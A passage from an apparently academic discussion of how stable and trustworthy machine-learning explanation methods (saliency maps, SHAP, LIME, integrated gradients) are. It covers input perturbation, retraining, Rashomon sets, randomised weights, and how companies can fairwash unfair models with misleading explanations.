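Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change to the model. A deep network divides its inputs into many regions, and within each region its output is roughly a flat plane. The gradient can change sharply where two planes meet. If this is the cause, the changed saliency map may correctly report a different slope, like the two gradients of the rippled function. But Ghorbani and colleagues also describe the danger of a doctor using the map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. Even a correct gradient could mislead a doctor who reads the map as showing where the tumour is. The experiment shows that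 such misleading pairs of images exist, but because it searched for the worst case, it can't show how often ordinary camera noise would produce one.

### A change in how the data are recorded

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, designed a test in which a change in the explanation could not be due to a change in the model's behaviour. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel, making black −1 and white 0, and made a second network by adjusting the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks gave the same output for every picture, and both were 98.3% accurate.

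The gradient maps were identical, but the maps from gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, were different. The lender's formula shows why. For the refused applicant, gradient × input attributes 2 × 30 = 60 points to income. Suppose the lender starts recording income as the difference from £40,000 and adds 80 points to every score to compensate. Her income is now recorded as −10, and her score is still 32. The gradient is still 2, but gradient × input now attributes −20 points to her income.

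Integrated gradients failed with a reference image of all zeros, since zero means black in one version of the data and white in the other, but passed with the darkest pixel value as the reference. When Kindermans and colleagues shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with both references, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanations. The only attribution method that passed both tests takes its reference from how the data vary, so it adjusts to the shift. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was smoothing.

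This experiment tests whether an explanation depends on a recording convention that has no effect on any prediction. It isn't strictly a test of input stability, because it changes the model along with the input and the shift isn't small. A failure is good evidence of a problem with the method or its settings, but the problem may be that the analyst has unknowingly changed the question. "Why is this picture different from a black one?" and "Why is it different from a white one?" have different correct answers. An analyst who keeps the reference at zero when zero changes from meaning black to meaning white has switched from the first question to the second.

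### Inputs that the model treats alike

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests use the wrong pairs of inputs, because two images that look alike to a person can be different to the model. When the researchers added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of one image, the model misclassified about half of the resulting images. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Blaming the explanation method for changes between such images would mistake the model's weakness for the method's.

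They therefore propose output similarity-based robustness. Two inputs count as similar only if they are close together and the model's raw score for the predicted class differs by no more than a limit δ. The measure is the average distance between the original input's explanation and those of similar inputs, so a lower value means greater robustness. To find similar inputs, they train a small image generator for each picture, which takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

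Kiourti and colleagues tested whether the new measure evaluates the explanation method separately from the model. For each of three datasets, they trained one network properly and another for only one or two passes through the data. The shorter training lowered accuracy from 99.1% to about 69% on handwritten digits, from 83.9% to 56.9% on small photographs, and from 94.5% to 76.5% on chest X-rays of patients with Covid-19, pneumonia or neither. An older measure, which uses nearby examples from the dataset, ranked the explanation methods differently for the properly trained and undertrained networks. On the photographs, integrated gradients moved from last place to fourth. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, fell from third place to last. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

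The constant order is useful for choosing a method before the model is final, but it may only reflect the size of the attributions. The definition uses the distance between attributions without rescaling them. If one method returns smaller numbers than another, its explanations will be closer together on every network, and it will rank higher every time. Rankings based on rank correlation would show whether this happened.

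The output condition is also looser than it sounds. The examples use δ = 5, and Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high limit to include as many similar images as possible. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's score divides its odds by about 148. In practice, then, the main requirement is that the label stays the same, which other tests already require. As printed, the formula for training the generator penalises images whose score has dropped by less than δ but not those with larger drops, which is the reverse of the stated aim.

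Even a strict version would not guarantee that the model processes both inputs in the same way. The decision tree refused both women, but by different rules. The measure would count them as similar because their outputs were identical, so a method that correctly reported the two rules would appear unstable.

Random noise can also produce cases that would never occur. For tabular data, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, address this by moving each case slightly towards a typical real case. They keep only altered cases with the same predicted class, choosing the settings so that at least 95% meet this condition, and average the rank correlation between the explanations over about 100 of them. An explanation fails this test when the order of the features changes, regardless of the size of their importance scores.

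Vascotto and colleagues tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the network. On Adult, a dataset of census records, integrated gradients was on average the least robust of the three. They argue that a good measure of robustness should give higher values when the neighbours, the slightly changed inputs, are realistic than when they are random. Switching to realistic neighbours should therefore make an explainer look more stable, even though the explainer itself has not improved.

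They also calculate the scores of known cases close to the one in question. If those are low, they mark its explanation as uncertain even if its own score is above the threshold, usually 0.8. This would warn the lender's analyst that an applicant's explanation looks stable but that similar applicants often receive unstable ones.

### Average change instead of the worst case

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, want to know how an explanation behaves under everyday noise. Their Explanation Reliability Index is

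1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations of randomly altered inputs. The index is 1 if the explanation never changes and approaches 0 as the average change grows. Other versions of the index cover redundant features, retraining and successive moments in a recording.

Integrated gradients appears more robust under this definition. Ghorbani and colleagues found the method fragile on CIFAR-10, whereas Sengupta and colleagues gave it 0.992 out of 1 for stability under noise on the same dataset. The networks were different, but both results could hold for a single network, because random noise is very unlikely to change a photograph's thousands of pixel values in the particular combination that disrupts the explanation. The index is appropriate for ordinary measurement error, but the worst case matters more if someone has a reason to manipulate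 the input.

Sengupta and colleagues stress that a stable explanation can be useless. In one comparison, a constant explanation scored 1.00 for stability over time, but a linear model using the features it selected accounted for none of the variation in the outcome. Gradient × input scored only 0.21 for stability, yet a linear model using its highest-ranked features accounted for 87% of the variation.

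Their ranking of methods calls for caution. A method called MCIR scores best, but they note that its drift Δ is zero by construction, so its first place isn't an experimental finding. Their main table also lists a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, which is impossible because an average distance can't be negative. In their test closest to medicine, which used recordings of electrical activity in the brain (EEG), integrated gradients scored 0.977 for stability from one moment to the next. But the table's drift for random attributions is even smaller and implies a score of 0.996. Either the table contains further errors or this version of the index doesn't distinguish reasonable explanations from random ones.

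*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer warning. It explains which features make a prediction uncertain instead of which features produced it, but it uses an ordinary measure, relative input stability. This measure divides the proportional change in the explanation by the proportional change in the input and takes the largest result over 50 altered inputs. Here are the paper's averages for a network that predicts wine quality, along with the rank correlation between repeated runs on the same input.

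| Method | Relative input stability (lower is better) | Rank correlation between runs (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 24.1 | 0.961 |
| Integrated gradients | 25.9 | 0.967 |
| Gradient × input | 26.2 | 0.966 |
| LIME | 510.4 | 0.128 |

SHAP comes first for input stability even though it ranks the features in a nearly random order each time it runs. Schiller and colleagues included SHAP and LIME because both rely on random sampling, so a good measure should rate them poorly.

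They also measured how evenly each method spreads its attributions, which may help explain this. The measure reaches its maximum, ln 11 = 2.398, when all 11 features receive the same amount. SHAP's value was 2.378, so its attributions are nearly equal. Small random changes to nearly equal attributions can reorder the features completely while hardly changing any attribution in percentage terms. But an even spread doesn't guarantee a good score, since LIME's value was almost as high, at 2.356, and it came last. Dividing by an attribution close to zero can make a small change look enormous, which may have happened with LIME.

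The order in the table also hides a lot of variation. When Schiller and colleagues compared the measure's rankings of the methods for different wines, the average rank correlation was only 0.136. On handwritten digits, all the methods they tested scored close to zero, so the measure barely distinguished between them.

### Models trained to resist altered inputs

In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to make it err, so that similar alterations are less likely to change its predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues cite two papers from 2017, by Ross and Doshi-Velez and by Dong and colleagues, which reported that networks able to resist such alterations were also easier to interpret. These findings suggest that adversarial training might also stabilise explanations, but a clearer explanation is not necessarily a more stable one.

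The link may well be weak for some explanation methods. Adversarial training limits how much the output changes near an input, but the gradient can still reverse while the output hardly moves, as it does for the rippled function. SHAP should benefit more, because Khan and colleagues proved that it is stable on a smooth model, provided the model is also smooth on the artificial inputs SHAP uses. An experiment that tested only one explanation method could therefore find a strong link or hardly any, depending on the method.

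The way stability is measured could also make a link appear. Suppose training halves all of a model's gradients. The differences between gradients are then halved too, and so is the local Lipschitz estimate. But the features keep the same order for every input, so the rank correlation between neighbours does not improve. A fair comparison has to rescale the attributions first, as Ghorbani and colleagues did by making the scores for each image add up to 1.

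Kiourti and colleagues go further and argue that a measure of an explanation method's robustness should not depend at all on the model's resistance to attack. Their experiment supports only part of this. They compared well-trained networks with badly trained ones, not ordinarily trained networks with adversarially trained ones. Also, even if the methods keep the same ranking across two networks, every method could still be more stable on one network than on the other.

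Developers can instead train for stable explanations directly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that a slightly generalised version of their ratio can serve as a training target for interpretable networks. Another paper would then need to check the result with a different measure. Kiourti and colleagues make a similar point about GreedyAS, an explanation method that should score well on a particular robustness measure because its designers built it to optimise that measure.

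### What the experimenter chooses

The two explanations from the start of this section, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for inputs 0.1 apart, can look acceptable or terrible depending on the measure. The last column shows the results when every attribution is ten times smaller, for instance because the model gives scores out of 10 instead of 100.

| Measure | Original numbers | Ten times smaller |
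|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz ratio | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| Reliability index, for this pair alone | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same top feature? | No | No |
| Same top two features? | Yes | Yes |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio also depends on the units of the input. They call it unitless, but this is true only if the inputs and attributions have no units. For the lender's formula, SHAP changes by 3 points when debt changes by £1,000, so the ratio is 3 if the lender records debt in thousands of pounds and 0.003 if it records debt in pounds. Experimenters can avoid this by putting all features on a common scale first.

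Different distances between explanations can produce similar rankings of the methods. Sengupta and colleagues repeated their comparison with three distances, and the rank correlation between the resulting rankings was at least 0.92. But all three distances depend on the sizes of the attributions, so a measure based only on the order of the features might rank the methods differently.

The radius can matter even more. Return to the version of the lender's model with the 12-point deduction. An applicant who owes £9,900 and has two years in the job is just below the £10,000 threshold. Once the deduction applies, SHAP splits it equally between debt and years. If the experimenter varies only her debt, by up to £50, the local Lipschitz estimate is 3. If the experimenter varies it by up to £200, some of the altered applicants cross the threshold, and the estimate rises to 87:

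√(6.3² + 6²) / 0.1 = 87

The 6.3 and the 6 are the changes in the attributions for debt and years, and the 0.1 is the £100 between her debt and the threshold. Without the deduction, the estimate would be 3 for both radii. SHAP correctly describes both models, so the difference between 3 and 87 does not reflect its quality. A low estimate on a simple model is equally weak evidence that a method is good.

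An explainer's score can also depend on which cases the experimenter samples. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same ratio with a radius of 0.1 and found that SHAP was more stable where the classes were clearly separated than where they overlapped. If this finding holds, a lender whose applicants are mostly clear cases will report a better stability score than a lender with many borderline ones, even if both use the same model and explainer. The researchers suggest giving people feature attributions where the classes are clearly separated and counterfactuals where they overlap, since a case with the other outcome is usually close by. Where the model has seen too little data, they would give no explanation.

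## Experiments that retrain the model or rerun the explainer

A lender can also keep an applicant's file the same and change the model, or only the random numbers that an explainer such as LIME draws. Researchers test model agreement by training several models on the same data for the same task, keeping those that predict about equally well, and comparing their explanations. They test repeatability by rerunning the explainer on the same model. Comparing models is the closest experimental test of Hancox-Li's idea of robustness, because each good model is a separate, though not fully independent, route from the data to an explanation.

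### One feature's importance across many good models

The researcher first needs a Rashomon set. As Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define it, the set contains every model f in a chosen class for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where L is the model's error, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error the researcher will accept. Finding every such model usually takes too much computing, so researchers sample the set by training many models with different settings and keeping the best ones.

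The earlier example had two correlated features, a and b, and the models 2a and 2b. If the correlation is 0.9 and the outcome is a + b plus random noise with a variance of 4, the best model is a + b, with an average squared error of 4. The models 2a and 2b each ignore one feature, but their error is only 4.2 because a and b are so similar. With 100 test cases, the measured gap between 2a and the best model has a standard error of about 0.18, so a modeller could easily miss the true gap of 0.2. No amount of data from this population would show that 2a is better or worse than 2b, because they are exactly equally accurate.

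Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) measure how much a model relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values among the cases. Reliance can be expressed as the error after shuffling divided by the error before, so a model that ignores the feature gets 1. For the model 2a, shuffling a raises the error from 4.2 to 11.8, so its reliance on a is 2.8.

| Model | Error | Reliance on a | Reliance on b |
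|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2a | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 2b | 4.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Model class reliance replaces the single number with a range, from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all good models, meaning those whose error is within a tolerance ε of the best. If ε is 5%, the range for feature a among linear models is 1.0 to 2.8, and a good model need not use feature a at all. If ε is 1%, the range is 1.2 to 2.0, and every good model uses both features. The range is therefore hard to interpret without knowing ε.

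Fisher and colleagues applied their method to public criminal records from Broward County to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on sex and race. They suggest that outsiders can also use the range to learn something about a proprietary model they cannot inspect. This works only if the model belongs to the class and predicts well enough to be in the set.

Separate ranges for a and b don't show how reliance on one feature relates to reliance on the other. Both ranges run from 1.0 to 2.8, but every good model makes real use of at least one of the features, because a model that used neither would have an error of 7.8. A variable importance cloud shows the relationship by plotting each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each feature. In the example, the points run from (2.8, 1.0) through (1.5, 1.5) to (1.0, 2.8), so models that rely less on one feature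 rely more on the other.

Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin, who introduced these clouds, found such a trade-off in real data on reoffending. They collected models that predicted reoffending about equally well and compared how much each relied on age, race, gender and prior criminal history. Race mattered less in models where criminal history mattered more. An analyst with only one of these models could have correctly reported that race was important to it, or that it wasn't, depending on the model. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) extended the cloud to SHAP in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* by pooling SHAP results across good models, and tried the method on criminal justice data and medical records. They credit Dong and Rudin with exposing an earlier overclaim that rested on a single model.

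### Whether more data brings the models together

In the example, with 10,000 test cases the standard error falls to about 0.018, and the modeller can reject both 2a and 2b in favour of a + b. Poiret and colleagues tested whether explanations of real data also converge as the amount of data grows. They tried 17 types of model on five public datasets, and for each dataset kept the three that predicted best. They trained these on 16, 32, 64 and so on cases, and calculated the average size of each feature's SHAP values on separate test data. They then compared each model's result with a consensus, the average over the three models when trained on the most data.

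On three datasets, the explanations moved closer to the consensus as the number of training cases grew. The rank correlation between sample size and similarity to the consensus was 0.77 for COMPAS, 0.86 for a diabetes dataset and 0.88 for the Framingham heart study. With fewer than 128 training cases, the explanations varied greatly.

The measure itself produces some of this convergence. The consensus includes each model's own explanation at the largest sample size, so similarity to it would probably rise as the sample size neared its maximum, even if the three models never became more similar to one another.

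The other two datasets showed no significant trend, for opposite reasons. On a set of 100 students, the models predicted almost perfectly and agreed from the start. On the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 borrowers, the models predicted about as well as chance, scoring between −0.07 and 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models this poor do not form a Rashomon set in any useful sense, so we can learn little about borrowers from whether they agree. Poiret and colleagues also saw versions of the same model agree closely when trained on very few cases, although they predicted poorly. The agreement fell as the researchers added data and later rose again.

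### Whether agreement is a sign of truth

Different models can give the same wrong answer, and real data don't include the right answer to check against. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, therefore simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of curved relationships and interactions behind the outcome. For each dataset they kept the ten best models they found, all within 3 percentage points of accuracy, and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values.

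A feature's rank typically varied across the ten models by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Some ranks varied far more. In one dataset with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh. The models' accuracy could differ by 3 points, or 30 of the 1,000 test cases, so some of the disagreement may come from slightly worse models.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether explanations were more accurate when the ten models agreed. They obtained the correct ranking by applying the same explainer to the process that had generated the data. Across the datasets, the correlation between the models' agreement and the accuracy of the feature ranking was 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement on the predictions themselves barely correlated with that accuracy (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). This fits the two-feature example, in which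 2a and 2b make similar predictions for most cases but rank the features in opposite orders.

Agreement was a weaker guide to whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME. This is unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the sizes of the attributions, not their signs. Two models could both rank income first even if income raises the outcome in one and lowers it in the other.

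These results are the most direct support for Hancox-Li's inference from agreement to a real pattern. But they probably make the inference look more reliable than it would be for a real lender, because the correlation of 0.79 comes from simulated records, which have no shared errors such as mislabelled columns or missing groups of refused applicants.

Even with clean data, some explanations were badly wrong. For the best model on each dataset, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one was high on average but only about 0.5 in the worst cases. Averaging the explanations of ten good models helped SHAP get the direction right more often, but some were still badly wrong. An extra 5 percentage points of accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in how often SHAP got the direction right. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a correct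 explanation of the data.

Wang and colleagues investigated because business researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the world, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer. In a review of 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME, they judged that 42.5% did this. In leading journals the share was 16.1%. They recommend using explainers to propose hypotheses and other methods, such as experiments, to test them. Hancox-Li envisioned a similar use by doctors, but would keep only the hypotheses that still appear when the model changes.

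### Models that behave identically

In most such experiments, the models are about equally accurate but still disagree on some cases. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) removed this disagreement in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 neural networks, differing only in their random seed, to drive a simulated taxi by copying an optimal driver's choices. A model checker, a program that examined every situation each network could reach, confirmed that 82 of them behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs.

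The 82 networks nevertheless gave different gradient-based rankings of the ten features. The 21 networks listed in the paper have nine different rankings among them. The differences are modest, since all 21 networks have the same top four features: whether the task is finished, the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates. Of these four, only the last three vary in order.

The networks can behave identically but have different gradients because the features are whole numbers. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, such as a hundredth of a unit of fuel, which never occurs in the simulation. The networks only have to make the same choices in the situations that do occur.

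Gross and colleagues then increased the number of jobs from five to seven for five of the networks. These networks' probabilities of success were 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. The networks therefore differed in a way that affected their success, which the original task could not reveal. The experiment does not establish that the feature rankings would have predicted which networks failed.

Gross and colleagues say the same effect could arise in language models, which write by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Their experiment doesn't test this. An equally strict test would be much harder because nobody could check two language models on every possible text, whereas the taxi simulation has only 72,064 states, few enough for a model checker.

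### Retraining after the data change

A lender usually retrains a model because it has new data, not to try another seed. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* reports tests of this situation on three datasets: home loan applications, census records on income, and national life expectancy. The researchers trained a neural network, changed the training data slightly, trained again, and compared explanations of the two networks' predictions for the same test cases. For life expectancy they used a real change in the data, training the first network on data from before 2012 and the second on data from all years. For the other two datasets they added random noise to the training data.

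The following results are for the loan applications, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The first column of figures gives the average share of the five most important features that stayed in the top five with the same sign. The second gives the share of applications for which all five did.

| Method | Top-five features kept | All five kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 55% | 1% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% |
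| SHAP | 70% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% |

A lender that gave each applicant five reasons would therefore have changed at least one of them for more than nine in ten applicants, unless it used SmoothGrad. The gradient, LIME and SHAP kept more of the top-five features on the census data, 84% to 97%, but those data have only six features, so any two sets of five share at least four.

The researchers think SmoothGrad does well because of its averaging, which doesn't make its explanations more faithful. Some of the change in the LIME and SHAP explanations may come from their random sampling rather than the retraining.

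The gradients changed more when the shift was larger, meaning the training data had more noise. The network's curvature also affected how much they changed. The default network used ReLU units, whose output bends sharply at zero. Replacing them with a rounded version called softplus reduced the average change in the gradient on the life expectancy data from 0.150 to 0.076.

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that pulls them towards zero during training, had the largest effect. On the life expectancy data, the average change in the gradient was 0.295 without it, 0.150 with a penalty of 0.001 and 0.003 with a penalty of 0.01. Scale could explain part of this, because networks with smaller parameters tend to have smaller gradients, and therefore smaller differences between them. But weight decay also helped the top five features stay the same, and that measure doesn't depend on the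 size of the gradients.

According to the paper's theory, a stronger penalty leaves fewer parameter settings where training can end, so the old and new parameters are closer together. The researchers advise lenders to use the strongest weight decay and the smoothest units that don't reduce accuracy, and to adjust the existing network to the new data when possible instead of retraining from scratch. When the researchers retrained from scratch, they used the same initial parameters both times, because earlier work had found that a new seed alone changes feature attributions. If a lender also changes the seed, agreement will probably be lower than in the table.

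This advice makes explanations last longer, which helps people who act on them. However, agreement between models obtained this way is poor evidence of what the outcome depends on. Suppose the outcome in the two-feature example depended only on a, so that 2a was the best model. With a weight decay of 0.1, training would produce 1.45a + 0.45b, with an error of 4.06 instead of 4. Every retrained model would give weight to b, even though the outcome doesn't depend on it, because the penalty is smaller when correlated features share weight. To find out whether the agreement reflects the data, the lender would have to vary the penalty too.

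### Running LIME a hundred times

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* tests whether LIME selects the same features when it is rerun on the same case. The researchers created data with eight features and divided the cases into six regions, with a different group of three features determining the outcome in each. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded the three features it selected each time.

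The features LIME selected varied between runs. LIME also tended to choose the features that defined the regions, and in some regions it chose these instead of the three that determined the outcome there. For one case, the researchers made the neighbourhood that LIME samples ten times narrower, and LIME then selected the right three. The forest had evidently learned the local pattern, so the earlier explanation was poor because of LIME's settings. Running LIME more times with the original settings would have made the wrong features look more certain.

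Repeatability also varied from case to case. The researchers trained a classifier that separated online messages about electronics from messages about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME selected the same three words, including "crypto", in every run. For another, most of the words it selected had no evident connection with either topic. An average over many cases would not show this difference, so a lender that wants to know whether the reasons it gives an applicant are repeatable has to rerun the explainer on that applicant's file.

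In a third test, the researchers studied the commercial risk scores behind the COMPAS data. They couldn't inspect the scoring model, so they trained a random forest to imitate it. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. The researchers called these explanations trustworthy and thought the real scoring model probably used demographic features.

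The repeated runs support a claim about the forest, but not about the scoring model it imitates. Another imitation might match the scores equally well while relying less on race, as some of Dong and Rudin's recidivism models did. Range estimates like those of Fisher and colleagues suit this question better because they cover many possible models.

### Explanations that survive random weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which destroys what the networks have learned, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The maps from some explanation methods barely changed.

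That stability is a fault because randomising the network completely changes the output that the map is supposed to explain. If the map stays the same, it must depend mostly on something else, such as the edges in the picture. People who see a map that outlines a bird may then believe that the network has learned to recognise birds, although an untrained network would produce nearly the same map.

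Gradient × input shows how this can happen. For the refused applicant, it multiplies the lender's weights for income, debt and years in the job by 30, 12 and 2. Suppose someone replaces the three weights with random numbers drawn evenly between −5 and 5. Income would still receive the largest attribution, ignoring the sign, about 80% of the time, because 30 is larger than 12 and 2. The method's main reason would therefore look stable across unrelated models. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem because it returns the new weights themselves, so each feature would come first a third of the time.

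The test of random weights complements the comparison of good models. An explanation meant to show a real pattern should stay the same across good models, but any explanation of a model should change when the model loses what it learned. Schuster and Boge's requirement that explanations differ for distinct cases and models has the same aim. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an explainer that returned random numbers would also pass.

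### The data and the model in use

When good models disagree about which feature matters most, the existing data are not enough to settle the question, but the disagreement can indicate which new data to collect. In the two-feature example, the models 2a and 2b give nearly the same prediction for most people because a and b usually have similar values. But for someone with a = 1 and b = −1, 2a predicts 2 and 2b predicts −2, while the true average is 0. Data from a few dozen such people would be enough to reject both models.

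The disagreement doesn't show whether the explanation of the model in use is correct. If the lender uses 2a, an explanation that attributes the prediction entirely to a is correct, whatever the explanation of 2b would be. To check the explanation, the lender has to test 2a itself, for example by changing b and confirming that the prediction stays the same.

Before attributing a change in the explanation to the choice of model, the lender should also measure how much the explainer's output varies when the model stays the same. Suppose an applicant's SHAP value for income has a standard deviation of 2 points when the lender reruns the explainer on one model, and 5 points when it also retrains the model each time. If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so retraining accounts for a standard deviation of √(25 − 4), or about 4.6 points. Most of the variation comes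 from retraining, so drawing more samples in the explainer would hardly reduce the total.

A correct explanation can stop being useful when the lender changes models. Someone refused by the model 2a learns, correctly, that only a counts, and may spend a year raising a without changing b. If the lender has switched to 2b by the time she reapplies, her effort will not raise her score.

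## Fairness and the choice among explanations

A lender that can choose between two equally accurate models, such as 2a and 2b, can also choose which explanation its applicants receive. Hancox-Li sees two ethical problems in this. The lender may pick whichever explanation looks best, and applicants may take the one they get as a justification of the refusal. A separate argument is that similar people are owed similar explanations as a matter of equal treatment. These arguments support different kinds of robustness, and in several cases people need faithfulness instead.

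### Choosing a model for its explanation

Organisations know that the public accepts some explanations more readily than others. Hancox-Li worries that they will select a model that appears to give race and gender very little importance, even if both appear important in many equally accurate models. He calls this a moral hazard. The organisation's explanation of the chosen model is accurate, but it leaves out context that might lead the audience to conclusions the organisation would not like.

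How much harm this does depends on the decisions. Suppose a lender has three equally accurate models:

| Model | Importance of sex in the explanation | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 60% | 50% |
| B | None | 60% | 50% |
| C | None | 57% | 55% |

Model B ignores sex but penalises part-time work, which is more common among women. If the lender replaces A with B, its explanations look better, but it still refuses as many women. If it replaces A with C, the gap in approval rates almost closes. Someone who sees only how much each model relies on sex can't tell B from C. The freedom to choose among good models, which Rudin welcomes, can therefore help women if the lender compares approval rates, but a lender that compares explanations instead may choose B.

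### Explaining an unfair model with a fairer one

A company can also keep its unfair model and construct a misleading explanation of it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program can construct such explanations systematically. The paper imagines a company that must explain its decisions to a group of people who complain of unfair treatment.

For the unfair models, they trained random forests on two datasets. One forest predicted from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive the positive prediction. Their program, LaundryML, then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitate the forest but have a smaller gap. It minimises

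(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

where the error is the share of people for whom the rules and the forest disagree, and β and λ set the weights of fairness and brevity. Aïvodji and colleagues tried 12 combinations of β and λ on each dataset and generated 50 rule lists for each combination. They kept the lists with at most half the forest's gap, and chose the one that agreed with the forest most often.

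| Dataset and groups | Forest's gap | Rule list's gap | Agreement with the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

They also ran a tool that ranks features by their influence on a model. On the census data, gender ranked second for the forest and last for the rule list. On the reoffending data, race fell from fifth place to thirteenth.

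An auditor might reject the second rule list because it contradicts the forest for one defendant in four. But a rule list can hide a gap between groups even when it agrees with the model in most cases. Suppose a lender receives applications from 700 men and 300 women, and approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. A rule list that approves 60 of the women the lender refused, and otherwise copies the lender's decisions, approves 60% of each group and agrees with the lender in 94% of cases.

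Aïvodji and colleagues also rationalised single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the census forest had rejected, they found a rule list that also rejected her and had no gap between men and women among the people most similar to her. These conditions are easy to meet, since a rule that rejects everybody would reject her and treat both groups alike.

In a larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) used logistic regression to explain several types of model on four datasets. They found explanations that were less than half as unfair as the model they explained, yet agreed with it more than 92% of the time on census income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit card default. The credit card result matters least, because the unfairness gaps in those models were only 1 to 4 percentage points. The misleading explanations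 also worked for people whose data was not used to build them.

These experiments show that fairwashing is possible, but not how often companies do it, because the researchers took the company's role themselves and used public data. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that fairwashing would be hard to detect, so a lack of known cases would not be strong evidence that it is rare. Researchers have also built models specifically to make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations.

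A company can mislead people by choosing among correct explanations of the same model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have received the loan with twice her income, and leave out that she would also have received it as a member of the favoured group. Requiring explanation methods to agree would not solve this, because two methods that both search for changes in income would agree and still not reveal the discrimination. Someone needs to check whether the applicant would have received the loan if only her group had been different.

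### Whether agreement or disclosure would remove the hazard

Suppose a regulator allowed lenders to give an explanation only if all equally accurate models yield it. A lender would gain nothing by choosing a model for its explanation, because any explanation it could give would be the same under every model. But many applicants would learn less. The applicant whose main reason differs between the lender's two formulas would receive no main reason, even though the lender knows which formula it used.

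The lender could also influence which models count. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the Rashomon effect and found that formal definitions of it tend to cover only one class of models or one prepared dataset. These definitions leave out the choices developers make earlier, when they collect data and select features. Ganesh and colleagues call a choice intentional if developers know its effect, conventional if they follow habit or convenience, and arbitrary if its effect is unpredictable, like that of a random seed. Much of the moral hazard comes from intentional choices. For example, if a lender deletes the column for sex before training, sex will have no importance in any of its good models.

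Agreement across models would not prevent fairwashing by a constructed explanation either. In one of Aïvodji and colleagues' tests on the census data, an explanation built to make a neural network look fair agreed with that network 95% of the time and with three other kinds of model 93% to 95%. A single explanation can therefore fit many models and understate the unfairness of all of them.

The defect in such an explanation is that it is unfaithful in a particular direction, which an auditor can check. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove a simple result about this. Write the explanation's answer for each person as the model's answer plus an error, and average over each group. Then

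explanation's gap − model's gap = average error in one group − average error in the other

In the example of the 300 women, the rule list's approval rate is 20 percentage points too high for women and correct for men, so it hides a 20-point gap between them. Any explanation that understates a gap in approval rates must err differently for the two groups. An auditor who has the lender's decisions and knows each applicant's group can measure these errors, or count the approvals directly. Applicants who see only their own decision can do neither, so the explanation can mislead them.

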